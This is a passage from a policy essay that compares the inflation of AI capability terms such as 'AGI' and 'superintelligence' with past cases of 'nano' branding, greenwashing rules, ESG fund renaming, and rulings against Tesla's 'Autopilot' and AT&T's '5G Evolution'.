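Magic Nano is the clearest example of a false alarm that came from a marketing label. Like Akerlof's honest car sellers, companies that used the word accurately suffered, because they had to defend themselves over a product that did not contain their technology. In a comment published by the Foresight Institute, Joanne Shatkin of the consultancy Cadmus Group called BfR's finding good news for the industry but a warning to anyone using "nano" as a marketing tool.

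### What "nano" on a label does to buyers

Capon, Gillespie and colleagues (2015), in *Comparative analysis of the labelling of nanotechnologies across four stakeholder groups*, surveyed 1,355 Australians by telephone in March 2013. About three in ten had never heard the word "nanotechnology". The interviewers explained it as science at a very small scale and said that more than 1,000 products already contained manufactured nanomaterials. After hearing this, 95% wanted labels on such products.

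Many also said a label would make them less likely to buy a product. The share was 73% for food, 57% for non-prescription medicines, 55% for sunscreen, 49% for pesticides and 29% for tennis rackets and computers. Capon and colleagues also asked academics in the field, and 55% of them would be less likely to buy labelled food, but only 7% a labelled racket. The answers differed greatly depending on whether the product would be eaten, so people were evidently not reacting to the word alone.

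The wording probably inflated the figures. People were asked only whether a label would make them less likely to buy, so they could not say it would make them more likely to, and people often claim to be more careful shoppers than they are. Capon and colleagues cite mixed evidence from elsewhere. In a Swiss experiment, a nano label on sunscreen made people think it riskier and less beneficial, though the label's design may have been alarming. When the European Union made nano labels compulsory on cosmetics, hardly anyone reacted.

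If most people would rather avoid nanomaterials in their bathroom, as these results suggest, Magic Nano's name looks like an odd choice. Perhaps shoppers see "nano" as clever in a product's name but worrying in a list of ingredients, though none of the studies tested this. The studies measured reactions to products. Nobody seems to have tested whether years of nano-branded trousers and sunscreen made people take warnings about molecular manufacturing less seriously, which would be a closer parallel to AI.

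### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The early history of "nanotechnology" is very similar to that of "AGI". People who imagined a hypothetical machine made the word exciting, and people who needed funding then applied it to work they were already doing. Drexler called his own word a marketing term in 2003, and Sam Altman said almost the same of "AGI" in 2026. But Drexler was complaining about a change that had hurt his funding and reputation, whereas Altman's company had gained from the word. Altman said AGI was irrelevant and also "sort of" here, which is closer to the hedging that Granqvist and colleagues found among nanotechnology executives.

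Mainstream nanotechnologists said that assemblers were impossible and that they had no intention of building them, whereas Meta and OpenAI openly aim to build superintelligence, and OpenAI has warned about it. The people who call superintelligence a fantasy are mostly outside the leading laboratories. So Drexler's fear that experts would deny the danger to protect the brand applies less well to AI, at least so far. But a company whose customers know "superintelligence" as a friendly assistant could come to find the older meaning inconvenient.

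Nanotechnology also had a measurable definition. BfR could settle whether a spray contained particles smaller than 100 nanometres by sending samples to two laboratories, whereas no laboratory could test whether a product is a "personal superintelligence". However, the definition did not stop anyone from labelling a spray "nano".

The largest difference from AI is that molecular manufacturing never arrived. Urbanomic's *Parallel Minds* suggests that public attention moved to AI partly because AI seemed more likely to fulfil the promises and threats of its founders. When a firm called its product nanotechnology in 2006, the word's meaning had changed, but the technology had not caught up with what Drexler meant in 1986. With AI, the technology has advanced too. GPT-6 Astra has a good claim to be AGI by at least one definition that is almost twenty years old, and no nanotechnology product has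 had a comparable claim.

Interest in the dangers of molecular manufacturing faded after 2003, but it might have faded even if the word "nanotechnology" had kept its meaning, since nobody had built an assembler. The record can't separate these two explanations, which also limits what the case can show about ignored warnings. AI is a better test because its abilities have kept rising while companies have loosened the terms. If public concern fell under those conditions, a lack of progress could not be the reason, and inflated terms would be a much more likely explanation. Polls up to September 2026 show no such fall.

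## Greenwashing: rules against vague claims and what they changed

The makers of Magic Nano could put "nano" on the can without showing that their spray contained anything nano. Companies used to have nearly as much freedom to call their products "green" or "sustainable", but European and British regulators have taken much of it away in the past five years. Environmental claims are therefore a good test of whether rules can make a loosely used word informative again, and what drawbacks those rules have.

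"Greenwashing" means misleading claims about environmental benefit. Jay Westerveld coined the word in 1986 for hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels to save the environment, according to *Greenhushing* (Daniel and Jinks, 2026). Generic claims, such as "eco-friendly" with no explanation, give regulators the most trouble. If a critic shows that the palm oil in an "eco-friendly" shampoo came from a cleared forest, the maker can reply that it meant the bottle. Without agreeing on what "eco-friendly" means, regulators either presume a meaning or require an explanation, and they leave the seller to provide the evidence. Elsewhere in advertising law, a vague claim can be excused as puffery, but vagueness in an environmental claim counts against the seller.

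### How the European ban works

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), which member states had to apply from 27 September 2026, bans generic environmental claims in marketing to consumers unless the seller can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance" relevant to the claim. An environmental claim is any voluntary message that states or implies that a product, brand or company is good for the environment, harmless to it, or less harmful than others. The claim is generic if it is in words, is not part of a sustainability label, and has no clear and prominent explanation "on the same medium", meaning the same packet, advert or web page.

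The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) gives three ways to demonstrate this. The product can hold the EU Ecolabel, hold an officially recognised national or regional ecolabel such as the Nordic Swan or Germany's Blue Angel, or reach the top grade under another EU law, such as class A on the energy label. The banned practice is on a list of those that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority does not have to show that the claim misled anyone or changed what they bought.

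A seller who wants to make a green claim can therefore either qualify to use a generic term or explain the claim. "Climate-friendly packaging" is generic. "100% of energy used to produce this packaging comes from renewable sources" is specific, so the ban does not cover it. The specific claim might be false, but someone can check it. The Commission generally advises sellers who have no room for an explanation not to make the claim.

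The evidence also has to support the specific term used. A top energy grade supports "energy efficient", but an Ecolabel does not support "biodegradable" if the criteria for that kind of product don't cover biodegradability. "Sustainable" is the strictest case because the European Union treats it as covering social matters such as working conditions as well as environmental ones, so excellent environmental performance is not enough to justify it. In practice, a company has to explain the term every time it uses it.

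The directive also restricts claims that are clear but exaggerated. A company may not advertise a product as "made with recycled material" when only the packaging is recycled, or call a product climate neutral because it paid for emission cuts elsewhere. A promise about future environmental performance needs a detailed public plan, with an independent expert checking progress. The rules also cover brand names, including registered trademarks, although a name may include "green" if shoppers would not take it as an environmental claim.

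Clancy (2026) reports in *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law* that fines can reach 4% of the revenue from the product in the country concerned, and that authorities can make a company run advertisements admitting to greenwashing. The rules have been in force for about ten weeks, too short a time to know whether they work.

### Why critics call it half a scheme

The EU planned two laws against greenwashing, but only one survived (Gros, 2026, *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*). The Commission proposed the other, the Green Claims Directive, in March 2023. It would have required companies to produce evidence for claims such as "climate neutral", and accredited outside bodies to verify that evidence before the claims appeared in marketing (Personal Care Insights, *EU Green Claims Directive withdrawal threat sparks political backlash and NGO warnings*).

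On 18 June 2025 the European People's Party, the largest group in the European Parliament, asked the Commission to withdraw the proposed Green Claims Directive. Two days later the Commission announced that it intended to do so. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Announces Intention to Withdraw EU Green Claims Directive Proposal* (2025) quotes the party's complaint about "overly complex" procedures. The last round of talks never took place. The European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims* notes that the Commission's 2026 work programme still lists the proposal as pending.

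Without a requirement to verify claims in advance, the ban on generic claims pushes companies towards specific claims that nobody has checked. A company that replaces "climate-friendly packaging" with a sentence about renewable energy has satisfied the ban whether or not the sentence is true. If it is false, the company has broken older rules against misleading consumers, but an authority still has to notice, ask for the evidence and bring a case.

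The summary at the top of Gros's article goes further, warning that companies will have "no clear way" of proving their claims. That is too strong for "eco-friendly", which a company can prove with an ecolabel, but fairer for specific claims. Still, the surviving half of the rules is the one that matters for words that have lost their meaning, because it forces sellers to replace untestable claims with ones that can be refuted.

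### Britain and the United States

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published the Green Claims Code in 2021 as guidance on how existing law applies to environmental claims. Its six principles require claims to be truthful and accurate, be clear, leave out nothing important, make fair comparisons, consider the product's whole life cycle, and have evidence behind them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published its Green Guides in 1992 and last revised them in 2012. They are also guidance and explain how the FTC interprets the general ban on deceptive practices.

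| | EU directive | UK Green Claims Code | US Green Guides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding, through national laws | Guidance on existing consumer law | Guidance on existing law against deception |
| "Eco-friendly", unexplained | Banned without an ecolabel or equivalent | Likely to mislead | Marketers should not use it |
| "Sustainable", unexplained | Banned, and an ecolabel is not enough | Likely to mislead | No specific guidance |
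| Must the regulator show that a claim is likely to mislead? | No, if it is generic | Yes | Yes |

The American reasoning about "eco-friendly" is the clearest of the three. An unqualified claim like that suggests many benefits at once, and a seller must be able to support every reasonable interpretation of its claims. Almost no seller could support all of them, so the FTC advises sellers not to make the claim. But in 2012 the agency declined to give advice on "sustainable", the word the EU treats most strictly, because it did not think it had a sufficient basis.

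The CMA can now fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, which puts stronger penalties behind British guidance on green claims. RPC's *Green claims update* (2026) reports that the CMA still considers these claims a priority, and that it may treat people who care a lot about the environment as vulnerable consumers, which could raise the fines. This is an unusual use of "vulnerable", but these consumers are the most likely to act on green claims.

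### Nike, Adidas and Vanguard

On 18 June 2025, Google showed an ad for Nike tennis polo shirts that included the words "Sustainable Materials". The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), an industry-funded body that cannot impose fines, found the ad with an AI system that scans online ads and ruled on it in *Nike Retail BV* (2025).

Nike had a reasonable defence. All the polo shirts in its summer range contained at least 75% recycled material, and according to industry data, making recycled polyester emits less carbon than making new polyester. Nike thought shoppers would understand the phrase to mean that some of its products contained such materials. It also pointed out that Google limits ad headlines to 30 characters and ad text to 90.

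The ASA accepted the facts about the shirts but still ruled against Nike. It called "sustainable" ambiguous and decided that shoppers would probably take it to mean that the shirts did no harm to the environment at any point in their life cycle. Nike had no evidence for that, and nobody could have, because every shirt takes energy to make and is eventually thrown away. The ASA also thought the advertisement had room for an explanation. It did not have to settle what "sustainable" really means, because it chose a demanding interpretation and asked Nike to prove it.

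The ASA only required Nike not to run the advertisement again in that form, to explain future claims and to hold strong evidence for them. Nike had already taken it down in June, more than five months before the ruling. CMS's *Environmental claims continue to be a key focus area for the ASA* suggests that some major companies may prefer to make misleading claims and risk a ruling, and mentions the view that the ASA is "toothless".

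Fifteen days after the Nike ruling, the ASA's system picked up an advertisement for "adidas Recycled Running Shoes". According to the ASA's *Adidas UK Ltd* (2026), Adidas argued that people would take this to mean that the shoes contained recycled materials. On 24 June 2026 the ASA banned the advertisement, along with others from Uniqlo and Calvin Klein. SGI Europe, a sporting goods news service, concludes that an absolute term now needs evidence about the whole product. "Recycled" is far more specific than "sustainable", which made the Adidas claim easier to test.

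The Australian case against the investment company Vanguard was also about a specific claim. Vanguard had told investors that an "ethically conscious" bond fund excluded issuers with significant business in fossil fuels, tobacco, weapons and several other industries, but nobody had researched or screened a significant proportion of the issuers in the fund. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission sued, and in September 2024 the Federal Court ordered Vanguard to pay A$12.9 million.

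Vanguard paid millions over a precise claim, while Nike had to promise to do better after making a vague one. The comparison is rough because the cases come from different countries and a court has powers that an advertising watchdog lacks. But if precise false claims are punished more heavily than vague ones, companies have a reason to stay vague. The EU ban reverses that incentive for consumer marketing, because a vague claim now breaks the law by itself.

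### Counting the claims

Rulings show what regulators object to, but not whether companies changed their behaviour afterwards. Finding that out requires counting the claims companies make. The British consumer group Which? did this in *How green are green claims?*, and the ASA has published three such counts: *Environmental claims in travel agent ads* (2025), its *Pulse Report* (2026) and *Clearing the air*.

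| Who counted | What they looked at | What they found | Comparison over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which? | 1,000 product listings with green claims, June 2024 | 62% failed checks on at least two principles of the Green Claims Code | None |
| ASA | 362,000 ads from major travel agents, August 2024 to June 2025 | 319 made environmental claims, and 213 of these probably broke the rules | None |
| ASA | 7.7 million online ads, September to November 2025 | About 1% made environmental claims, three quarters of them absolute | None yet, but the ASA will use it as a baseline |
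| ASA | About 140,000 airline ads, after five rulings in 2023 | Five ads, all from one advertiser, repeated the claims the ASA had ruled against | After only |

Which? collected the 20,000 listings often mentioned in reports of its study, but removing duplicates and irrelevant products left about 8,800. Of these, 22% made a green claim, and the 62% figure comes from a sample of 1,000 products that did. A listing that failed a check did not necessarily break the law. Which? used the AI model GPT-4o to apply 24 checks to the text of each listing, and a listing could fail for not pointing to evidence that the company had on file. Which? discarded two further checks because the model was too strict on them.

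The most solid finding, from *How can consumers trust companies' eco claims?* (Concha, 2025), is that 88% of the descriptions with words such as "eco" or "sustainable" gave no justification, explanation or context for them. Concha, the chief economist of Which?, thinks this suggests the Green Claims Code "may not be working as it should". That could be right, but the Code was almost three years old when Which? collected its listings, and nobody had run the same checks before the Code was introduced, so we can't tell whether the share has risen or fallen since then.

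The proportion was similar in the ASA's travel sweep, where 67% of the ads with environmental claims probably broke its rules. They came from 23 advertisers. Again there is no earlier figure, so the sweep doesn't show whether the problem was growing.

In the study of 7.7 million ads, about 87% of the ads that the model flagged contained an environmental claim, and the model found about 63% of all the ads that did. Correcting the 61,000 flagged ads for both errors gives roughly 84,000, or 1.1% of the total, which is consistent with the headline figure of about 1%. The ASA's figure of 75% for absolute claims is easier to misread, because the ASA counts any claim without a comparison as absolute, including "plastic-free", which anyone can test. The two vaguest common words, "sustainable" and "eco-friendly", appeared in 27% and 16% of the flagged ads, so fewer than half of those ads used either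 word.

Only the airline check followed up on particular rulings. The ASA searched for claims similar to those it had already banned and found five ads in 140,000. The banned phrases had probably become rare by then, but the ASA published no count from before 2023, so the result can't show how much of that the rulings caused. An airline that switched to a different green phrase might also have escaped the search. Airlines had not given up on green claims altogether. The 2025 study still found some that relied on carbon offsetting, and the ASA was investigating one of them. In November 2025, 21 airlines agreed with EU authorities to change their environmental marketing, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EU Enforcement Action* (2025).

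None of these counts included a survey of shoppers. Which? says that researchers still need to find out how different failures affect consumers, so even a clear fall in vague claims would not show whether people had started to believe the remaining ones.

### What happened to fund names

The best before-and-after evidence comes from investment funds. Between 2019 and mid-2024, the share of EU retail funds with words such as "ESG" (environmental, social and governance) or "sustainable" in their names rose from 5% to 15%. Managers had a reason to add these words, since the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, found in *Fund names* (2025) that funds that did so attracted more money in the following quarters than other funds.

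In May 2024 ESMA published guidelines that tie particular words to particular holdings. Existing funds had until 21 May 2025 to comply.

| Word in the fund's name | What the fund has to do |
|---|---|
| "Transition", "social" or "governance" | Put at least 80% of its investments towards its environmental or social aims, and exclude tobacco, controversial weapons and companies that violate international standards of conduct |
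| "ESG", "environmental" or "impact" | All of the above, and exclude companies that earn more than set shares of their revenue from fossil fuels |
| "Sustainable" | All of the above, and hold at least 50% in sustainable investments |

The fossil fuel limits exclude any company that gets at least 1% of its revenue from coal, 10% from oil or 50% from gas. A manager whose fund holds such a company can sell the shares or drop the word from the fund's name.

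ESMA (2025) collected notices to shareholders from the 25 largest EU fund managers and found 924 funds that had responded to the guidelines. Roughly 400 changed only their names, 325 changed only their investment policies, and 200 changed both. Of the 600 renamed funds, 61% dropped every ESG term and another 21% switched to a term with looser conditions, for example from "Sustainable" to "ESG".

These figures do not show how many funds changed their holdings, because some managers may already have been avoiding fossil fuel companies and only put this in a binding policy in response to the guidelines. To see what happened to the money, ESMA looked at the portfolios of 4,017 funds. After the renaming, the amount that funds with environmental or sustainability terms in their names held in companies that broke the fossil fuel limits fell from €17.4 billion to €5.9 billion. All of that fall came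 from funds changing their names. Over the same period, the amount in funds with no ESG term rose from €0.2 billion to €11.1 billion, and the total across all the funds barely moved.

The change did very little for the climate, but it worked well as a way to make the words informative. An investor who saw "sustainable" on a fund in 2025 could infer more about its holdings than one who saw it in 2023, and this would have been true even if no fund had sold a share. The funds that gave up the words were also mostly the ones that should have. A fund holding any of the offending companies was about 60% more likely to change its name than a similar fund holding none, and each extra percentage point of such holdings raised the probability by about two points.

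Funds that kept their ESG terms also cut their fossil fuel holdings by more than 40% from April 2024, or about €5 billion, while funds that dropped the terms cut theirs by about €0.5 billion, much like ordinary funds. ESMA takes this as a sign that the guidelines encouraged managers to make their portfolios greener. That inference is uncertain because investors were pulling money out of the funds that kept the terms, which explains part of the fall, and the trend seems to have begun before the final guidelines. Managers who already planned to sell also had the least reason to drop the terms.

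Under the guidelines, almost half of the funds that dropped all their ESG terms put another word in their place, usually "Screened", "Scored", "Select", "Advanced" or "Committed". None of these words has conditions attached, and ESMA says it could be a problem if managers intend them to suggest the same thing. The German campaign group Finanzwende accused 674 funds of using new names to get round the climate rules. This should worry anyone planning a similar rule for AI, because a rule that lists particular words encourages sellers to find others. The EU ban on generic claims addresses this by covering "similar statements" as well as the examples it lists.

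Funds with fossil fuel holdings were about 65% more likely to change their names if an American company ran them than if a European one did, probably because ESG had become a political liability in the United States. The manager's nationality made hardly any difference for funds without such holdings.

### Greenhushing

The main harm that critics attribute to these rules is greenhushing, when companies say less about real environmental benefits because they fear accusations of greenwashing. Shoppers who care about the environment then lose accurate information. Daniel and Jinks, lawyers who advise companies on advertising, call greenhushing a developing trend. They acknowledge other motives, such as not wanting to be publicly held to a target, but consider the risk of enforcement an important one.

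In the ASA's travel sweep, more than 99% of the ads made no environmental claim. The ASA calls this "a missed opportunity" and suspects that advertisers are unsure what they may say. But the result is poor evidence that fear of the rules kept advertisers silent. A 90-character holiday ad leaves out almost everything, and the sweep has no earlier figure to show that travel agents ever mentioned the environment more often.

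However, green claims were still common in British product listings, which have more room for them. A study by the British Retail Consortium and the company Provenance found green claims on 74% of nearly 132,000 products on seven supermarket websites, according to Sustainability Online's *Three quarters of UK products feature some sort of environmental claim*. The study rated about one claim in seven as highly likely to mislead. Which? found green claims on only 22% of listings, but it looked at many kinds of goods besides groceries. Neither figure rules out that green claims used to be more common.

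The high share of absolute claims in the ASA's large study is ambiguous evidence on whether fear of the regulator is silencing companies. If fear were silencing them, the riskiest phrases should disappear first, and they have not. However, the companies most likely to go quiet are the careful ones that read the guidance. If they stopped making claims, the careless ones would be left, as in Akerlof's used-car market, and the share of absolute claims could still be high.

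The fund data give a better indication of how many accurate labels were lost. If funds with fossil fuel holdings were 60% more likely to change their names, then for every eight of them that did so, about five similar funds without such holdings did too. Some of those five may have dropped a term that described them accurately. Others may have failed a different condition, such as the requirement to hold 50% in sustainable investments, or only swapped one ESG term for another. The number of accurate labels lost could therefore be anywhere from zero to quite large, and ESMA did not try to estimate it.

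A rule against vague claims can be worthwhile even if it causes a fair amount of greenhushing. In the illustrative figures used earlier, 100 of 10,000 systems have some property, and under loose labelling only 3% of the labelled systems have it. Suppose a rule cuts false use of the label from 30% to 1%, but also deters half of those entitled to it, so that true use falls from 90% to 45%. The label now appears on 45 systems that deserve it and 99 that do not, so 31% of labelled systems have the property. That is lower than the 48% under strict use with no one deterred, but about ten times the 3% under loose labelling. The drawback is that 55 unlabelled systems now have the property, instead of 10.

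### What carries over to AI terms

The requirement to explain a word or drop it would transfer to AI quite easily. Under a rule like the EU's, a company could call a product superintelligent only if it stated, on the same page, what the product does better than people and which people. Microsoft would have to write that its system diagnosed simulated cases more accurately than generalist physicians. That claim is still impressive, and people can check it, whereas "medical superintelligence" can mean several things. Nobody would need to agree on a definition of superintelligence first, just as the ASA never needed one for "sustainable". The ban on making a claim about a whole product when it is true of only one part would also fit, since several companies use "superintelligence" for a system that excels in a single field.

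A company can also comply with greenwashing rules by earning the word it uses, but there is no equivalent for a term like "AGI". An ecolabel has published criteria, anyone with a list of a fund's holdings can work out its share of coal companies, and regulators can measure emissions in grams. General intelligence has no agreed measure, and even a single test can be unstable, as when GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. A certificate for "AGI" would need a body to choose one of the competing definitions, and OpenAI and Microsoft's plan for an expert panel did not last.

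"Sustainable" and AI capability terms are more alike than they seem, because neither has an agreed measure. European regulators refuse to certify the word "sustainable" and require an explanation instead. They measure narrower things, such as energy use, and could treat AI the same way.

Energy labels also show what to do when technology catches up with a term. Fridges and washing machines improved so much that the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above its top grade of A, and by then most of the scale was useless. In 2021 the EU went back to a plain scale from A to G with much harder standards. The grades needed this reset even though nobody had cheated. Capability terms also lose their meaning as technology improves, but no authority can reset them.

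A regulator would also struggle to presume what people take AI capability terms to mean. The ASA could guess at "sustainable" because it is an ordinary word that shoppers have some sense of. The European Commission notes that authorities can judge what an average consumer would expect without commissioning a survey. But many people cannot say what "AGI" stands for, so a regulator that judged its meaning this way would be close to inventing one. The FTC's decision in 2012 not to advise on "sustainable" without a sufficient basis looks like the sounder precedent.

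These rules apply only to sellers, and mainly to what they tell consumers. The EU directive does not normally cover reports to investors. A similar rule for AI might cover an advertisement for "personal superintelligence", but probably not an executive who tells reporters that AGI has arrived, and certainly not a senator or a campaign group that uses the word loosely. Much of the stretching of terms described so far happened in interviews, essays and press briefings.

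Silence would also do more harm in AI. If Nike stops mentioning recycled polyester, a few shoppers choose a slightly worse shirt, but if fear of a regulator demanding proof stops a laboratory from describing its model as better than people at breaking into computers, the public loses information that warnings depend on. The EU directive offers part of a solution. Its definition of an environmental claim excludes statements that the law requires a company to make. A rule against loose capability terms in advertising could make the same exception, provided that another law required laboratories to report what their systems can do.

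## Rulings on misleading technology claims

In Europe, a seller who calls a shirt "sustainable" now has to explain or justify the word. Technology claims mostly fall under the general law on misleading advertising, which leaves sellers more room to be vague. Cases about "Autopilot", "5G" and a "robot lawyer" show how courts and regulators have handled names that suggested more ability than the product had.

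### How courts and regulators judge a claim

Advertising law permits puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. "The best coffee in the world" is puffery, whereas "twice the caffeine of any rival" is a checkable factual claim. In 2000, a US appeals court applied this distinction to Papa John's slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court held that the slogan alone was only an opinion, but that it became a misleading statement of fact alongside advertisements comparing Papa John's sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the claim affected what anyone bought.

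The FTC considers the net impression that an advertisement leaves on consumers acting reasonably. An advertisement can be deceptive even if every word is true, for example if the essential qualification is in small print that few people read.

The FTC also requires substantiation: an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The agency can therefore act against a claim without proving it false. This matters for AI because it would be hard to prove that a chatbot is worse than a lawyer, but the agency can easily ask its maker for the test results.

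Under a separate test for statements to investors, a company breaks US securities law if it misleads them about something a reasonable investor would consider important. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. Companies can also defend forecasts that came with meaningful warnings, but this defense does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, which OpenAI was preparing in September 2026.

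Courts and regulators ask what an audience would take a word to mean, whereas the fixed-definition test compares a product with an earlier definition. A company can therefore pass one test and fail the other.

### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In 2016 Germany's motor transport authority, the KBA, asked Tesla to stop using the name because it was misleading. According to Electrek (2016), Tesla replied that the aerospace industry had used "autopilot" for decades for systems that work under a pilot's direct supervision.

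This is a decent defence by the fixed-definition test, since an aircraft's autopilot does work under supervision. The Wettbewerbszentrale, a German association that polices unfair competition, sued anyway over the web page where customers ordered a Model 3. Munich's regional court ruled for the association in July 2020 in *Irreführende Werbeaussagen über Fahrassistenzsysteme eines Pkw* (LG München I, 2020). The judges thought that most people believe an aircraft's autopilot flies parts of the journey without any human intervention, and would expect the same of a car.

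Tesla submitted a survey in which 98% of respondents said that "Autopilot" did not make them think the car could drive entirely by itself. The court gave it no weight because only Tesla drivers had taken part. The judges relied instead on their own understanding as possible buyers. They didn't need evidence that the page had misled anyone, because German law requires only a sufficient risk of misleading people.

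According to a note at the bottom of the order page, drivers had to supervise the functions then active. But the note also mentioned "autonomy functions" that would need proof over billions of kilometres, and the court thought this left readers unsure whether some of those functions were already active. Warnings in the manual and on the car's screen did not help Tesla either, because customers see them after buying. The court banned the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

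Tesla appealed and kept using the terms in the meantime, autoevolution reported. A higher court in Munich decided the appeal in October 2021, according to InsideEVs. It refused to ban "Autopilot" because the website's intended readers understood that Tesla's cars in Germany could not drive autonomously and were not allowed to (Basic Thinking, 2022). The court did uphold part of the case, including the complaint about automatic driving in cities, but Tesla had already removed the wording. Germany's highest civil court declined to hear a further appeal in July 2022, which made the result final.

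The two Munich courts were considering the same word on the same web page. They disagreed about what a reader already knew.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses car makers and dealers, so it could threaten Tesla's sales in the state. It objected to "Autopilot", to "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to a sentence promising trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". After a five-day hearing in July 2025, a judge found the two names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that the department accepted the findings in December, but put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect.

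Tesla had argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016. According to Electrek (2026), the judge wrote that the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". A company that calls its product "superintelligence" and defends the name as open to interpretation might not persuade this judge. But the DMV also had a clear fact to rely on, the system's place on the car industry's scale of automation levels. In the Munich case, both sides agreed that Tesla's system was at Level 2, where the driver has to pay constant attention. AGI has no scale that both sides of a dispute would accept in the same way.

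Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California by 17 February 2026, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it avoided both suspensions.

Tesla has dropped that name in Europe as well. Dutch regulators approved a restricted version of the system in April 2026 and stressed that a car equipped with it "is not self-driving", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). On 6 October Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading. By then Tesla had offered to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", and Germany supported its request for approval across the European Union. The ministry, whose support Tesla wanted, obtained the new name in talks that began the previous month,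 whereas the Wettbewerbszentrale had spent about three years in court without getting "Autopilot" removed.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, found that Tesla's German page was a translation of the American one with the name changed. The page still claims that the system is "7x safer" than human drivers, a comparison with an estimated American average, according to a footnote. Its last heading translates as "The future is autonomous". American customers can still subscribe to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for $99 a month.

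Buyers have had more trouble than regulators in challenging misleading technology claims. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, broke up a class action by people who said Tesla had deceived them about full self-driving. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court did so because nobody had proved that all the members saw the same allegedly false statement on Tesla's website. The court did not decide that the statement was true, but buyers will often not sue on their own over the price of a software package.

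### What the name did to drivers

Survey evidence supports the regulators' view that a product's name affects what people believe about it. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, surveyed about 2,000 drivers on the names of five driver-assistance systems. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. No more than 33% thought so for any other name. The others included Cadillac's "Super Cruise", the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving, so the names would have misled respondents about both products.

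However, in the institute's 2022 survey of about 600 people who regularly used one of three systems, 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. These drivers were evidently influenced by more than the name. People probably learn more from driving hands-free on a motorway than from a brand. Different kinds of people also buy Cadillacs and Nissans.

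Both surveys recorded what people said, not how they drove. California's change would allow a better test because similar cars now have a different label there. If the label affects how people drive, those who bought after February 2026 should look away from the road less often than earlier buyers, after accounting for software changes.

Such a survey would be harder to conduct for products advertised as superintelligent. A researcher can list what is unsafe to do while Autopilot is on, such as reading or taking a nap, but an advertisement for "personal superintelligence" might lead people to underestimate some other system that they have never used.

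### "5G Evolution" and "4G"

In 2017 the American phone company AT&T began calling upgraded parts of its 4G network "5G Evolution", and in 2019 a "5GE" icon appeared on customers' phones. T-Mobile, a competitor, complained to the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, which has no legal power to impose its decisions. The body ruled against AT&T, which appealed.

Neither side disputed that AT&T's "5G Evolution" network was 4G, but the appeal panel concluded that people would not learn this from the word "Evolution". The reason given in BBB National Programs' *After Appeal, NARB Recommends AT&T Discontinue '5G Evolution'* (2020) is that the E in LTE, the existing technology, already stands for "evolution", so a customer could well think that the network had finished evolving into 5G. The panel also objected to the longer slogan, "5G Evolution, The First Step to 5G", because a reasonable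 person could take it to mean that a basic 5G network was running and a better one was on the way.

The same reasoning applies to softening adjectives such as "personal" and "humanist". A qualifier corrects a misleading word only if the audience recognises it as a qualifier, and people could easily take "personal superintelligence" to mean a friendly form of superintelligence.

AT&T disagreed with the decision but complied with it in its advertising. Customers still saw the icon on their phones because the regulator's powers cover advertisements and not the device itself, according to Fierce Network's *AT&T to stop using '5G Evolution' in ads after unsuccessful appeal*. AT&T had also kept the icon after settling a lawsuit over the label brought by Sprint, another competitor.

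AT&T's customers could at least compare the claim with a technical standard. Ten years earlier, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency responsible for mobile standards, had loosened its own use of "4G". It had first spent years setting requirements for the fourth generation of mobile networks, officially named IMT-Advanced. In October 2010 it assessed six proposals and harmonised them into two technologies, which the ITU (2010) described as "true 4G technologies". No carrier was selling either to the public yet.

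Carriers were already selling LTE and WiMAX, the predecessors of the two approved technologies, as "4G", and some also used the term for improved 3G. But Canadian carriers with the same kind of improved 3G network usually called it "3G" or "3G+", according to IT World Canada's *ITU softens on the definition of 4G mobile*.

On 6 December, less than seven weeks after announcing "true 4G", the ITU stated that the term, "while undefined", might also apply to LTE, WiMAX and improved 3G that was substantially better than the first 3G networks. It made this concession deep in a press release about the opening of a seminar. Engadget's *ITU capitulates, admits that the term '4G' could apply to LTE, WiMAX* (2010) attributed the concession to the carriers' loose use of the word. The ITU did not give that as its reason, but the networks had not changed since October.

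The ITU did not relax the requirements for IMT-Advanced, so engineers could still check whether equipment met the standard, but in public use "4G" came to cover almost any fast network. This is a clear example of term inflation, because the older standard was written down and the technology did not yet meet it. The broader usage also made later complaints harder, because after December 2010 a carrier accused of mislabelling improved 3G could quote the ITU.

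### AI washing

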